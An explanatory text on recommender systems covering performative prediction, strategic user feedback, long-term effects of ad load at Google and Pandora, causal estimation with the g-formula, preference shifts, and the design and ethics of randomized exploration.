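Strategic users are one case of a broader problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's real error, its performative risk, is the average loss on the data it produces:

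PR(θ) = E( ℓ(Z; θ) ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining on the latest log. Each new model is the best fit to data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E( ℓ(Z; θ) ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

One of the paper's examples can be adapted to a recommender. Suppose a model predicts that sports fans click a sports story with probability 0.5 + θ, while the true probability is 0.6 + 0.2θ, because a higher prediction itself encourages clicks. (For everyone else, the probabilities mirror these around 0.5.) Retraining goes as follows:

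| Model | θ | Predicted click rate for fans | Actual click rate for fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 0.1 | 60% | 62% |
| Third | 0.12 | 62% | 62.4% |
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right for its own log, but it doesn't have the lowest performative risk. A model with θ = 1/6 predicts a click rate of 66.7% when the actual rate is 63.3%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against the stable model's 0.2344) because it pushes click rates further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish reducing error by learning from reducing it by steering, which is what the platform does here.

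Logs from several successive models, as in the table, show how reactions change with θ. A company could extrapolate from them if the change is gradual. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point when the data distribution responds only mildly to the model and the loss function is well behaved. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that work on performative prediction assumes this kind of smoothness instead of starting from what users want. The assumption fails for a user of the film service who suddenly switches from horror to comedy.

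A recommender may also reach a stable point, where its predictions keep matching its log, and still be far from the best recommender available. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero will reach a stable point. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points end up at the model with the highest performative risk.

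### Evidence from live platforms

There is little field evidence on people's beliefs about algorithms. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry cite reports that Uber drivers changed which rides they accepted and cancelled after the company changed its algorithm. Drivers have money at stake, so they have more reason to learn how the algorithm works than someone choosing a song does.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large-scale randomized field experiment on a related question: what happens when a recommender learns from behaviour that had a temporary cause. A platform ran a campaign to promote a social good, and the recommender learned from the resulting changes in behaviour. The platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to the algorithm because persuasion or novelty alone would not explain some of the patterns well, including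 a shift in the mix of categories in people's feeds. The experiment shows that a recommender can turn a temporary response into a lasting change in what people see. It isn't evidence of strategic behaviour, because users were responding to the campaign rather than trying to steer their recommendations.

### Buttons, surveys and private modes

Platforms can ask for explicit feedback, such as likes and follows, instead of interpreting plays and skips, but the music experiment suggests that they can't take it at face value. Participants' likes and dislikes depended strongly on how the algorithm was described, while average listening time hardly changed. Haupt and colleagues argue that platforms can take explicit feedback at face value because giving it doesn't require people to sacrifice any enjoyment. But this also makes it easy for people to use a thumbs-up to steer. One participant gave a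 thumbs-up to a song they hated by the band Blink-182 to get more punk music, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm".

That thumbs-up is accurate as a request for more punk, but it misleads the platform if the platform treats it as a rating of the song, which might affect whether other people hear it. A button labelled "more like this" would avoid some of this confusion, provided the platform didn't also count it as praise for the song.

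Surveys have the same weakness. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* notes that people may give false answers to questions about their preferences to influence later recommendations, for themselves or for others. They have less reason to do so if they believe their answers won't affect their own feed, but then the platform can't use those answers to personalize it. Switching to a signal that people don't know about works only until they find out. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect that if a platform starts tracking how fast people scroll, people will eventually scroll strategically.

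They recommend removing the reasons for steering instead. For example, a service could offer several feeds, so that someone in the mood for something unusual can switch feeds without affecting the main one. They call a platform trustworthy if users gain nothing by steering and get at least a certain level of benefit from behaving naively. The second requirement rules out a service that shows only videos everyone hates, since that would also give nobody a reason to steer.

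A private mode, in which the platform promises not to learn from what people watch, is another way to remove the incentive. In the TikTok survey, 28 of the 100 respondents said they would use such a mode to watch things they currently avoid or that would otherwise clog their feed, or to explore more. Haupt and colleagues suggest turning it on automatically for mainstream items, which reveal little about individual tastes. The platform could still count those views when comparing items across its whole audience, because no single person's views would noticeably change the totals. But people will behave naturally only if they believe the promise. Also, 14 respondents said they wouldn't change their behaviour because they would get less personalized videos.

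## Users changed by past exposure, in Google's ad blindness study

Users may plan ahead by skipping a song to keep similar songs away, but they also change in ways they don't plan. After months of useless ads above their search results, they may stop looking at that part of the page, and after months of useful ones they may look there more often. Google's researchers call these habits ads blindness and ads sightedness. In both cases, users' reactions to an ad depend partly on the ads they saw months earlier.

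A long A/B test is not enough to measure such habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the habits often have a much smaller effect than the change to the page itself, and that the page's effect also varies with the season and other system updates. If the gap between the two groups widens in the third month, the cause could be a new habit or the approach of Christmas, and Google found it basically impossible to separate the two by modelling.

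### Giving people with different histories the same ads

Google's solution was to compare people who see the same ads today but saw different ads before. Suppose A is the current system and B shows more ads. The click rates per ad might be as follows (the figures are invented):

| Ads in past months | A today | B today |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% |
| B | 9% | 7.2% |

A long A/B test compares 10% with 7.2%, so its result mixes the effect of today's page with the effect of habit. The first of Google's two designs, the post-period, switches everyone to A when the test ends. Any remaining difference, here 10% against 9%, must come from what the two groups saw earlier. But the company can't measure the effect of habit until the test ends, which can take several months.

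The second design, called cookie-cookie-day, gives results while the experiment is running. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. One group of cookies gets B every day. A second group also gets B, but Google picks its members again each day from a large pool of cookies that otherwise get A, so they have almost no experience of B. The daily comparison is between 8% and 7.2%.

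People who clear their cookies or search on a second device keep their habits, so both designs probably understate how much people change. Hohnhold and colleagues also considered whether the change they measured was an artifact of long-lived cookies. They think this is unlikely because ad quality predicted the size and direction of the change, and there is no reason for a cookie artifact to vary with ad quality.

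### The speed of learning and the cut in mobile ads

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve fits this reasonably well:

change after t days = final change · (1 − e^(−bt))

The final change differed among the ten cases, but the same learning rate b worked for all of them. The shared rate matters because a typical study lasted only about three months. If half of the final change took two months, for instance, a three-month study would capture about 65% of it, and researchers would have to estimate the rest from the curve.

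The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), reports that these habits depend mainly on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. Google used this finding to build a model that predicts long-term changes from short-term measurements. Each study supplied a single data point, and several studies tested similar changes, so the researchers had to guard against overfitting. They left out changes to page design, which they found much harder to predict.

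Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years, because the long-term effects on phones were strong. A short test could easily have favoured more ads, since extra ads bring in money at once and users take months to form the habit of ignoring them. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, but they don't say by how much, and mobile search was changing for many other reasons in those two years.

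### Pandora's 21-month trial

The music service Pandora published much more detail about a similar question. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned each listener to one of nine levels of advertising for the whole trial. Listeners at the highest level heard an average of 5.0 ads an hour, and those at the lowest heard 2.7.

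By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening hours by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% by the end. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a trial of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three.

Most of the loss came from people using the app on fewer days or leaving altogether. Listening per active day fell by 0.4% for each extra ad, which accounts for about 18% of the total loss. A log with one row per session would therefore miss most of the harm, because people who stay away add no rows.

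Google's designs remove the immediate effect of the page and isolate the habit, while Pandora's trial measures both together. The companies also studied different behaviour, which may explain why Pandora's effects took much longer to settle than a typical Google study lasted. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months, so a company can't assume that one waiting period suits every outcome.

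### What Pandora's log would have shown

Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect without the experiment, using only the 18 million listeners in the control group. These listeners heard different numbers of ads because advertisers' demand varied, even though Pandora treated them all alike.

| Method | Change in listening per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Randomized trial | −2.1% |
| Log, no adjustment | −3.5% |
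| Log, adjusted for earlier behaviour, age and postcode | −6.3% |
| Log, using differences in advertiser demand across regions and age groups | −11.5% |
| Randomized trial, only people already listening in May 2014 | −2.3% |
| Log, changes over time in the same people | −6.6% |

Every estimate from the log was too large, and the more elaborate methods did worse than the raw comparison. For paid subscriptions, the log-based methods got the direction wrong, suggesting that more advertising would reduce subscriptions when it increased them.

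Goli and colleagues suspect that much of the error comes from limits on repetition. An advertiser might limit its campaign to three plays per listener per day. People who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer ads for the rest of their listening. Heavy listeners therefore have fewer ads per hour in the log, which makes ads look more harmful than they are. Adjusting for how much people listened before the trial doesn't remove this problem, because their listening keeps affecting how many ads they hear, month after month.

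Statisticians call this time-varying confounding. A person's listening habits are a confounder because they affect both the ads the person hears next and how much the person listens next. But earlier ads have already changed those habits, and that change is also part of the effect Pandora wants to measure. The same thing happens when a recommendation changes someone's taste and the system then responds to the new taste.

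### Two sessions with a video app

Suppose a video app shows each new user either a woodworking video or something else in the first session, with equal probability. Some users then become interested in woodworking and follow a channel about it, which the log records. This happens to 60% of those who saw the woodworking video and 20% of the others. In the second session, the app shows a woodworking video to 80% of followers and 20% of everyone else. The outcome is whether the user comes back the next day:

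| | Woodworking in second session | Something else in second session |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 60% return | 50% return |
| Others | 20% return | 10% return |

The company wants to compare showing everybody woodworking in both sessions with never showing it. Under the first policy, 60% of users would become followers, and the return rate would be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. Under the second, the return rate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Of the 26-point difference, 10 points come directly from the second video and 16 from the change in taste.

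An analyst with a log of 10,000 users might simply compare the people who happened to get each sequence:

| Videos shown | Followers | Others | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking twice | 2,400 | 400 | 54% |
| Something else twice | 200 | 3,200 | 12% |

This gives a difference of 42 points, which is far too large. The app chose followers to see the second woodworking video, so 86% of the people who saw two are followers, whereas only 60% would be followers under the policy.

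The usual way to correct for a confounder is to compare people who share the same value of it, in this case the same taste. Among followers, the difference between the two sequences is 60% − 50% = 10 points, and among the others it is 20% − 10% = 10 points. The analyst would therefore estimate the policy's effect at 10 points. The true effect is 26 points, because the policy also adds 16 points by changing people's taste, and comparing people with the same taste removes that part. Ignoring taste altogether would give an estimate of 42 points.

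### The g-formula

In 1986, the epidemiologist James Robins published a solution to this problem, now known as the g-formula. Let a₁ and a₂ be the items in the two sessions, and let x₂ be what the log records about the user between them. For users with the same recorded features at the start, the average result of showing a₁ and then a₂ is

E( Y(a₁, a₂) ) = Σ P(x₂ | a₁) · E( Y | a₁, x₂, a₂ ), summing over the values of x₂

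The second term compares people with the same x₂, as ordinary adjustment does. The first term averages over the mix of x₂ that a₁ would produce, so the result includes the change in taste. This calculation gave the 44% and 18% in the example. If users differ at the start, the analyst applies the formula within each group and averages the results.

The g-formula also avoids a less obvious error, which comes from adjusting for whether users followed the channel. Suppose half of the app's users are already woodworkers, which the log doesn't record. Woodworkers return 60% of the time and everyone else 20%, whatever the app shows. Woodworkers always follow the channel, but other people follow it only if their first video was about woodworking. Half of the followers who saw that video are woodworkers, so 40% of them return. All of the followers who saw something else are woodworkers, so 60% return.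 Adjusting for following therefore makes the woodworking video look harmful by 20 points, although it has no effect. The g-formula gives 40% in both cases. Everyone follows after the woodworking video, and 40% return. Only half follow after a different video, so the average return rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

Besides ruling out interference and policy-reactive users, the formula requires two conditions at every step. The first is that no hidden confounder affects the choice of item:

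Y(a₁, a₂) ⊥ A₁ | x₁

Y(a₁, a₂) ⊥ A₂ | x₁, A₁ = a₁, x₂

Here x₁ is what the log recorded before the first session. The unrecorded woodworkers don't violate this condition, because the app had no information about who they were beyond x₂ when it chose videos. They would violate it if they searched for woodworking videos and the log mixed those viewings with recommended ones.

The second condition is support at every step:

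π₀(a₁ | x₁) > 0, and π₀(a₂ | x₁, a₁, x₂) > 0 for every x₂ that can follow a₁

If the app always showed woodworking to followers, the log would contain no follower who got something else in the second session. The return rate if the app never showed woodworking could be anything from 8% to 28%, because a fifth of users would follow the channel anyway and nobody would know how often they return when shown something else. Systems that personalize well tend to have this problem, since they quickly act on any sign of interest.

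A company that stored the propensities can instead use IPS, multiplying the propensities across sessions. A follower who saw woodworking twice had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of getting that sequence, so the weight is 2.5. For a non-follower who saw it twice, the probability is 0.1 and the weight is 10. The log contains 1,440 returns from these followers and 80 from these non-followers, so the estimate is (1,440 × 2.5 + 80 × 10) / 10,000, which is again 44%.

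### How quickly the data run out

Randomizing every recommendation satisfies both conditions, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of sessions. With ten items chosen uniformly in each of five sessions, there are 10⁵ possible sequences, so in a log of a million users, about ten will have seen any particular one. If 10% of users who see that sequence react, the IPS estimate will rest on about one reaction, and its standard error will be about 10 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Reducing the error to one point would take about 100 million users.

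A target policy that resembles the logging policy needs much less data, but small differences still compound across sessions. Suppose the differences in a single session reduce the effective sample size by a factor of 1.2. If the sessions are independent, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 2.5 after five sessions and about 9,100 after fifty.

Google and Pandora avoided this by keeping each person's treatment constant. Pandora had about 1.8 million listeners in each of its nine groups. If it had instead drawn a new advertising level for each listener every month, there would have been 9²¹ (about 10²⁰) possible histories over the 21 months, and almost certainly no listener would have had the highest level throughout. But a trial with constant treatments can compare only a few simple policies, so it can't show whether a different order of ads, or of videos, would have been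 better.

Analysts can also assume that a short summary of a user's history, such as the last ten items or a score for each interest, is enough, and pool users with the same summary. A randomized log allows a partial check of this assumption, because if it holds, older items should make no difference among users with the same summary. Pandora's results are a reason for caution, since a summary of only the last month would have missed a process that took over a year.

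### Estimating changes in taste from a log

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' tastes. They worry that a system trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. They train a model on past interactions to infer each user's preferences and how recommendations change them, then run it with the new recommender's choices. In simulations, where they knew the true preferences, the model estimated the changes well. A recommender penalized for moving preferences outside a range they considered safe avoided manipulating users and still got engagement.

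The simulations test the method in a world that largely matches its assumptions. A real log records choices but not preferences, so the model needs a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Suppose someone's share of clicks on woodworking videos rises from 20% to 40% over two months. Their taste may have changed, or they may have always liked woodworking and only now learned which videos are good. Both explanations fit the log, but they can lead to different predictions about a new recommender. The model also needs data on histories similar to those the new recommender would create, which is the support condition again.

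Hidden confounders add a further difficulty because small errors in each session's weight multiply. A history of five recommendations, one per session, each with an estimated propensity of 10%, has an IPS weight of 10⁵, or 100,000. If a hidden factor can change the odds of each recommendation by up to 1.5 times, the limits described earlier for a single decision put each session's weight between 7 and 14.5. The weight for the whole history could then be between about 17,000 and 640,000.

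Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that even a little confounding at every step can badly distort the estimated value of a policy. They get useful bounds by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one decision. In the example above, the weight would then lie between 70,000 and 145,000. They tested the method on simulated treatment of sepsis and simulated support for autistic children, where the assumption is plausible because a single early decision may depend on unrecorded factors.

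The assumption might suit a recommender whose users arrive through a friend's link, for reasons the log doesn't record, and then watch only what the system picks. It fits poorly when users search for things themselves in every session.

### Which preference counts

Even a company with perfect data on all these changes would have to decide whether to use the user's judgment from before, during or after the recommendations. Suppose someone rates a varied feed 7 out of 10 and a woodworking feed 4. After five weeks of the woodworking feed, they would rate it 8 and the varied feed 5. After five weeks of the varied feed instead, their ratings would still be 7 for the varied feed and 4 for the woodworking feed.

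The varied feed is better judged by the person's original tastes, but judged by later tastes, each feed is better for someone who has been using it. If the company adds up enjoyment over time, which feed is better depends on when it stops counting. If the woodworking feed is rated 4, 5, 6 and 7 in its first four weeks and 8 every week after that, its total is lower than the varied feed's for nine weeks, equal at ten and higher from then on. A g-formula with unlimited data could provide all these numbers, but choosing among them is a value judgment.

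Judging recommendations by users' tastes from before they saw them guards against manipulation, but it also penalizes a service that helps someone learn to enjoy opera. Judging by later tastes gives credit for that, but it also rewards a system for making people content with whatever is cheapest to supply. Carroll and colleagues suggest accepting changes that stay close to a safe baseline, such as the way people's tastes would have developed without the system's interference. Somebody still has to choose that baseline, and a log from a platform where everyone gets recommendations has no direct record of it.

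The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that platforms serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It suggests asking users directly, running surveys or relying on signals that take some thought or effort. This helps when an impulse conflicts with a considered wish, but recommendations can change considered wishes too. A user who became interested in woodworking through recommendations may sincerely give different answers in January and June.

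Whether to trust a person's later behaviour over their earlier behaviour may depend on why they changed, which a rise or fall in clicks does not show. People who stop looking at ads because the ads were poor have learned something true, so there is a good case for trusting their later behaviour. Google's finding that ad quality drives the change fits this explanation. Someone who has come to prefer woodworking after seeing little else has not necessarily learned anything about the alternatives, so there is less reason to trust the later preference.

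## Randomized recommendations on a streaming homepage

Choosing some recommendations at random and recording the probabilities is a remedy for many of the problems in the earlier cases. Recommendations chosen this way are called exploration traffic. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) describes a simple version from a television streaming platform with over 100 million monthly users. The homepage is a stack of rows, most of them personalized. Near the bottom, the platform added a row called "Something Completely Different", which the system fills with titles drawn uniformly at random from an approved pool, regardless of who is watching.

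### Finding a cheap position

Television viewers scroll with a remote control, seldom search, and expect something good in the first few rows, so random titles at the top could easily put them off. Chen and Hegde therefore measured the share of sessions in which people scrolled far enough to see each position on the page, and the share of all homepage engagement that each position received. For the random titles, they chose a position that was visible in about 10% of sessions and accounted for about 1% of engagement. If those titles attracted no viewing, the immediate loss would be about 1% of homepage engagement.

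They compared this row with the more obvious method of mixing random titles into the main "Recommended for You" row. To keep the amount of exploration similar, they reasoned that if the main row accounts for 20% of engagement, random titles in 5% of its positions should account for about 1%. A control group saw no random titles. The results were:

| Placement of random titles | Change in engagement | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
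|---|---|---|---|
| Separate row near the bottom | +0.28% | 0.062 | −0.01% to +0.57% |
| Mixed into the main row | −0.13% | 0.431 | −0.45% to +0.19% |

(The intervals are calculated from the p-values.) Neither change is statistically significant, but the test is fairly good evidence that the separate row does no harm, because its interval hardly extends below zero. The interval for the main row includes a loss of nearly half a percent, so the test doesn't show that mixing in random titles is harmless. Chen and Hegde don't compare the two placements with each other. If the three groups were equally large, the 0.41-point gap between the placements would be about two and a half standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a difference than either result in the table.

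### Using the random data

Over one week, viewing was spread much more evenly across titles in the random row than on the homepage as a whole. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every title is equally popular and approaches 1 if a single title gets all the viewing. It was 0.203 for the 500 most popular titles in the random row and 0.494 for the 500 most popular overall. Much of the usual inequality therefore seems to come from how often the system shows each title. The comparison is rough because the random row uses a vetted pool of titles and reaches a particular set of users.

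The platform then used the data to find new candidates for its personalized rows. For each pair of titles A and B, it measured how much previous viewers of A watched B when B appeared in the random row. If the association was strong and based on enough data, the system began considering B for anyone who had recently watched A. In an A/B test, this raised engagement by 0.94% (p < 0.001), several times any plausible loss of engagement from running the random row.

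However, the control group in this test had no additional source of candidates, so some of the gain might have come from adding any new source, even one built from ordinary viewing data. A third group using the same method on ordinary data would have shown how much the randomness contributed.

### What a known random draw repairs

If the pool has 1,000 titles, each title has a propensity of 1/1,000 in every draw for every viewer. The log therefore has support for any policy that chooses from the pool.

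Random selection also prevents hidden confounding, because nothing about the viewer affects the draw. Suppose the site with keen and casual users had chosen between items A and B by tossing a coin. Each item's 5,000 viewers would have been about half keen and half casual, and the logged click rates would have been the correct 25% and 20%, even though nobody recorded who was keen. Later dropping a feature from the click model, as in Criteo's simulations, would not matter either, because the draw never used any features.

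These guarantees apply to the people who reached the row, the titles in the pool and the position near the bottom. In about 90% of sessions, nobody scrolls that far. Suppose a drama and a comedy have these click rates:

| | Sessions that reach the row (10%) | Other sessions (90%) | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 3% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Comedy | 2% | 4% | 3.8% |

The random row correctly shows that the drama does better among people who scroll down, but the comedy would do far better if everybody saw both. The log contains click rates only for people who scroll down. Even if position made no difference, the Manski bounds for the drama's click rate across all sessions would run from 0.3% to 90.3%. People who scroll down have passed over everything in the personalized rows, so they probably differ from those who stopped early. If the platform improves its top rows, fewer people will scroll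 down, and those who do may be a different mix.

Titles outside the pool have a propensity of zero. The platform reasonably filters out titles with known quality or policy problems, but data from a random row can't show whether the filter also removes titles that some people would love.

A title may also do better or worse in a more prominent position. In the random row, it appears among other random titles, under a heading that leads viewers to expect something unusual. At the top of the page, it would compete with titles chosen for that viewer. Mixing random titles into the main row would provide data on prominent positions and on people who don't scroll, but would probably make the recommendations worse for viewers than a separate random row does. Neither placement solves the problems of interference between test groups and policy-reactive users, who may click on a random title to steer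 what they see next.

### How many showings it takes

For an item with a click rate of 1%, the standard error after n random showings is √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). To get it down to 0.1 percentage points, the item needs about 9,900 showings. The total depends on how much the company wants to know:

| What the company wants to estimate | Random showings needed |
|---|---|
| One item's click rate | 9,900 |
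| Click rates of 1,000 items | 9.9 million |
| Click rates of 1,000 items in each of 100 user groups | 990 million |

Suppose the platform has 100 million users who each open the homepage ten times a month, and that each view of the random row displays five titles. The row would then produce 500 million showings a month. Estimating average click rates for 1,000 titles would take less than a day, and estimating them separately for 100 user groups would take about two months. But each group would contain a million people, whose tastes would vary. With 10,000 groups, collecting the data would take over 16 years.

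Random titles alone provide too little data to learn one person's taste. An average user would reach the row once a month and see 60 random titles in a year, out of 1,000. At a 1% click rate, that gives an expected 0.6 clicks. A personalized system therefore has to combine data from many people through a statistical model, so its predictions for one person depend on the model as well as on the random data.

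Ranking items takes more data than measuring their click rates. To separate a click rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1% by two standard errors, each item needs about 83,000 random showings. Users get worse recommendations during these showings. If a personalized title in the same place would get clicks 3% of the time, each random showing loses 0.02 clicks on average. Measuring 1,000 items with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would lose about 200,000 clicks, and doing so separately for 100 groups would lose about 20 million.

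Researchers outside the companies can get an idea of these limits from *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), a public dataset from Kuaishou. For two weeks, Kuaishou replaced some recommended videos with ones drawn uniformly at random from a set of 7,583. The dataset has 1,186,059 of these random showings to 27,285 users, with 12 kinds of reaction for each, including likes and viewing time. Earlier public datasets with random recommendations were much smaller, covered few items or left out user identities.

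KuaiRand has only about 156 random showings per video. For a video with a 1% click rate, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. The row-matching method from the Yahoo study has the same limit, because if a new policy picks one of the 7,583 videos for each visit, only about 156 of the 1.2 million rows will match. The data are more useful for testing whether a model correctly ranks the roughly 43 random videos that each user saw.

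Gao and colleagues also dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which cut the number of users from more than 200,000 to 27,285 and probably left mainly heavy users. Kuaishou kept the probability of inserting a random video secret for commercial reasons.

### Choosing the probabilities

Because uniform randomization shows people many things they don't want, companies have tried random choices that favour popular items. *An Unbiased Data Collection and Content Exploitation/Exploration Strategy for Personalization* (Hong and Boz, 2016) describes how Yahoo did this with 5% of the traffic on its French homepage. The system showed each article with a probability proportional to its estimated click rate and recorded that probability so the data could be reweighted later. Clicks per page view were higher than with the chronological list these users had seen before, but lower than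 on the regular personalized page.

To save computing time, Yahoo's system multiplied each article's estimated click rate by a random number between 0 and 1 and sorted the results. This produces different propensities from drawing articles in proportion to their estimated click rates. If two articles have estimated rates of 20% and 10%, a proportional draw would put the weaker one first a third of the time, but Yahoo's method does so only a quarter of the time. An analyst who assumed a third would weight the weaker article's clicks by 3 instead of 4 and underestimate its click rate by a quarter.

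*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* works out which probabilities are best if the goal is an accurate IPS estimate. For a single context, the variance of the estimate from n visits is

variance = (1/n) · ( Σₐ π(a)² · m(a) / π₀(a) − V(π)² )

Here m(a) is the click rate of item a. The variance is large when the logging policy rarely shows an item that the target policy shows often and that people often click. If the company knows the target policy and the click rates, the best logging probabilities are proportional to

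π(a) · √m(a)

In the paper's example, users click item A 90% of the time and item B 10% of the time, and the target policy would show A on 10% of visits and B on 90%. Its true click rate is 18%. The possible logging policies include:

| Share of visits showing A | Click rate while collecting data | Standard error after 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 1.2 points |
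| 25% | 30% | 1.06 points |
| 10% (the target policy) | 18% | 1.2 points |

The rule selects a logging policy that shows A on 25% of visits. This gives a more accurate estimate than running the target policy, and a higher click rate during data collection. A company could please far more users by showing A on 90% of visits, but it would collect too little data on B. The paper calls this conflict the reward–coverage trade-off. It almost disappears when the target policy already favours what people like. If the target policy showed A on 90% of visits, the best logging policy would show it on 96%.

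Chen and Hegde's choice of position involves a similar trade-off. Randomizing a row near the bottom of the page loses little viewing, because few people see the row and those who do don't watch much from it. For the same reasons, researchers can learn little from its data about the rest of the page.

The rule requires click rates, but the company is usually collecting data to learn them. If it knows neither the click rates nor which policies it will want to evaluate, uniform randomization gives the smallest worst-case error. If it has rough predictions, the paper recommends moving them towards their average. For example, if the average is 4% and half of the variation in the predictions is noise, a prediction of 10% should become 7% and one of 2%, 3%. This prevents the system from withholding an item because of one bad prediction.

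Good predictions can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In one of the paper's simulations, the target policy chose among the ten best of 10,000 items. A log of 1,000 visits that showed only the ten items with the highest predictions was as informative as 100,000 visits with uniform randomization. This is plausible, because a uniform log of 1,000 visits would show one of the ten best items only about once. But the personalized log has no data on the other 9,990 items. If the company later wants to evaluate a policy that differs more from its predictions, it will have the same support problem again.

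### Google's evidence on long-term benefits

The usual argument for exploration is that users lose a little now and gain more later. The later gains are hard to measure, partly because test groups interfere with each other. Google tried to measure them in the study that also kept two sets of creators apart. *Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of that study's paper, begins by reporting that when Google reserved several slots for new and little-known items, the number of daily users who had a satisfying experience fell within two weeks.

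In a separate four-week test, the system hid a random 10% to 50% of the catalogue from each user. It hid the same items at every visit and found extra candidates to replace them. The number of satisfied users fell roughly in proportion to the share hidden, and the loss grew over time. Su and colleagues infer that increasing the number of items people find would make users happier. This is plausible, but hiding items at random also removes people's favourites, while exploration adds items that don't yet have an audience. The benefit of adding 10% could therefore be much smaller than the harm from removing 10%.

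They then tested a more selective method, which adds randomness to an item's predicted score in proportion to the prediction's uncertainty. New videos get larger random boosts, and well-known ones mostly keep their usual positions. The number of satisfied users rose steadily during a six-week test. However, as with other random rankers, the propensities take a lot of computation, so the log is hard to reweight.

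A three-month study of a system with this and other exploration features measured how many items became successful. An item stopped getting extra exposure once it had enough positive reactions, and only later reactions counted, so the extra exposure couldn't directly inflate the result. About 50% more items than in the control group passed each high threshold, from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions. This is good evidence that the usual system overlooks items with large potential audiences. The study doesn't report a direct effect on user satisfaction, so the argument about satisfaction still relies on the test that hid items.

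### Who pays, and who agreed to it

The data from a bad random recommendation mostly benefits future users rather than the person who saw it. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) note in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that this may be considered unfair. However, Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) argue in *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* that exploration can also improve the experience of current users, because people sometimes enjoy being surprised.

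Randomization can also hurt creators. A slot given to a random video is unavailable to an established creator, who may depend on the income. Newcomers benefit on average, but a video for beekeepers may do badly with a random audience. If the platform uses those reactions to rank the video, beekeepers may never see it.

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) discusses the ethics of systems that experiment on people automatically, using three principles: respect for autonomy, minimal risk, and a fair distribution of risk. The streaming row does fairly well on autonomy and risk, since it is separate from the main recommendations, has a name that hints at its contents, and contains only vetted titles. It does less well on fairness, because the people who see it are mostly those who found nothing they wanted higher up, though this burden is small for films. Bird and colleagues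 are more concerned about systems in fields like healthcare and transport, where a bad random choice could do serious harm.

Kuaishou inserted its random videos "without user awareness", so users couldn't decline. Companies have a statistical reason not to label each random item, because people behave differently when they think an algorithm is tracking particular signals, as the music player experiment showed. But a company could ask users in advance whether they are willing to see occasional unlabeled random items. The data would then describe only the people who agreed.

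### Learning without deliberate exploration

Random recommendations might be unnecessary if users are varied enough. A greedy algorithm can get stuck on a bad item because it never explores. But if its predictions differ between users, it may still try every item on someone. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that this variation can replace deliberate exploration under certain conditions.

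Suppose each user has a score x, spread evenly from −1 for people who love action films to 1 for people who love comedies. An item's reward, measured relative to an average evening, is its slope times x. The algorithm estimates a slope of 0.5 for item A and −0.2 for item B, so it shows A to comedy fans and B to action fans. If B is actually a comedy with a slope of 0.8, the action fans' reactions will soon correct the estimate, and the algorithm will start showing B to comedy fans. Whatever the two estimates are, the algorithm shows each item to half of the users.

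The general condition, covariate diversity, requires that for every direction u,

the smallest eigenvalue of E( X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ) is at least λ₀ > 0

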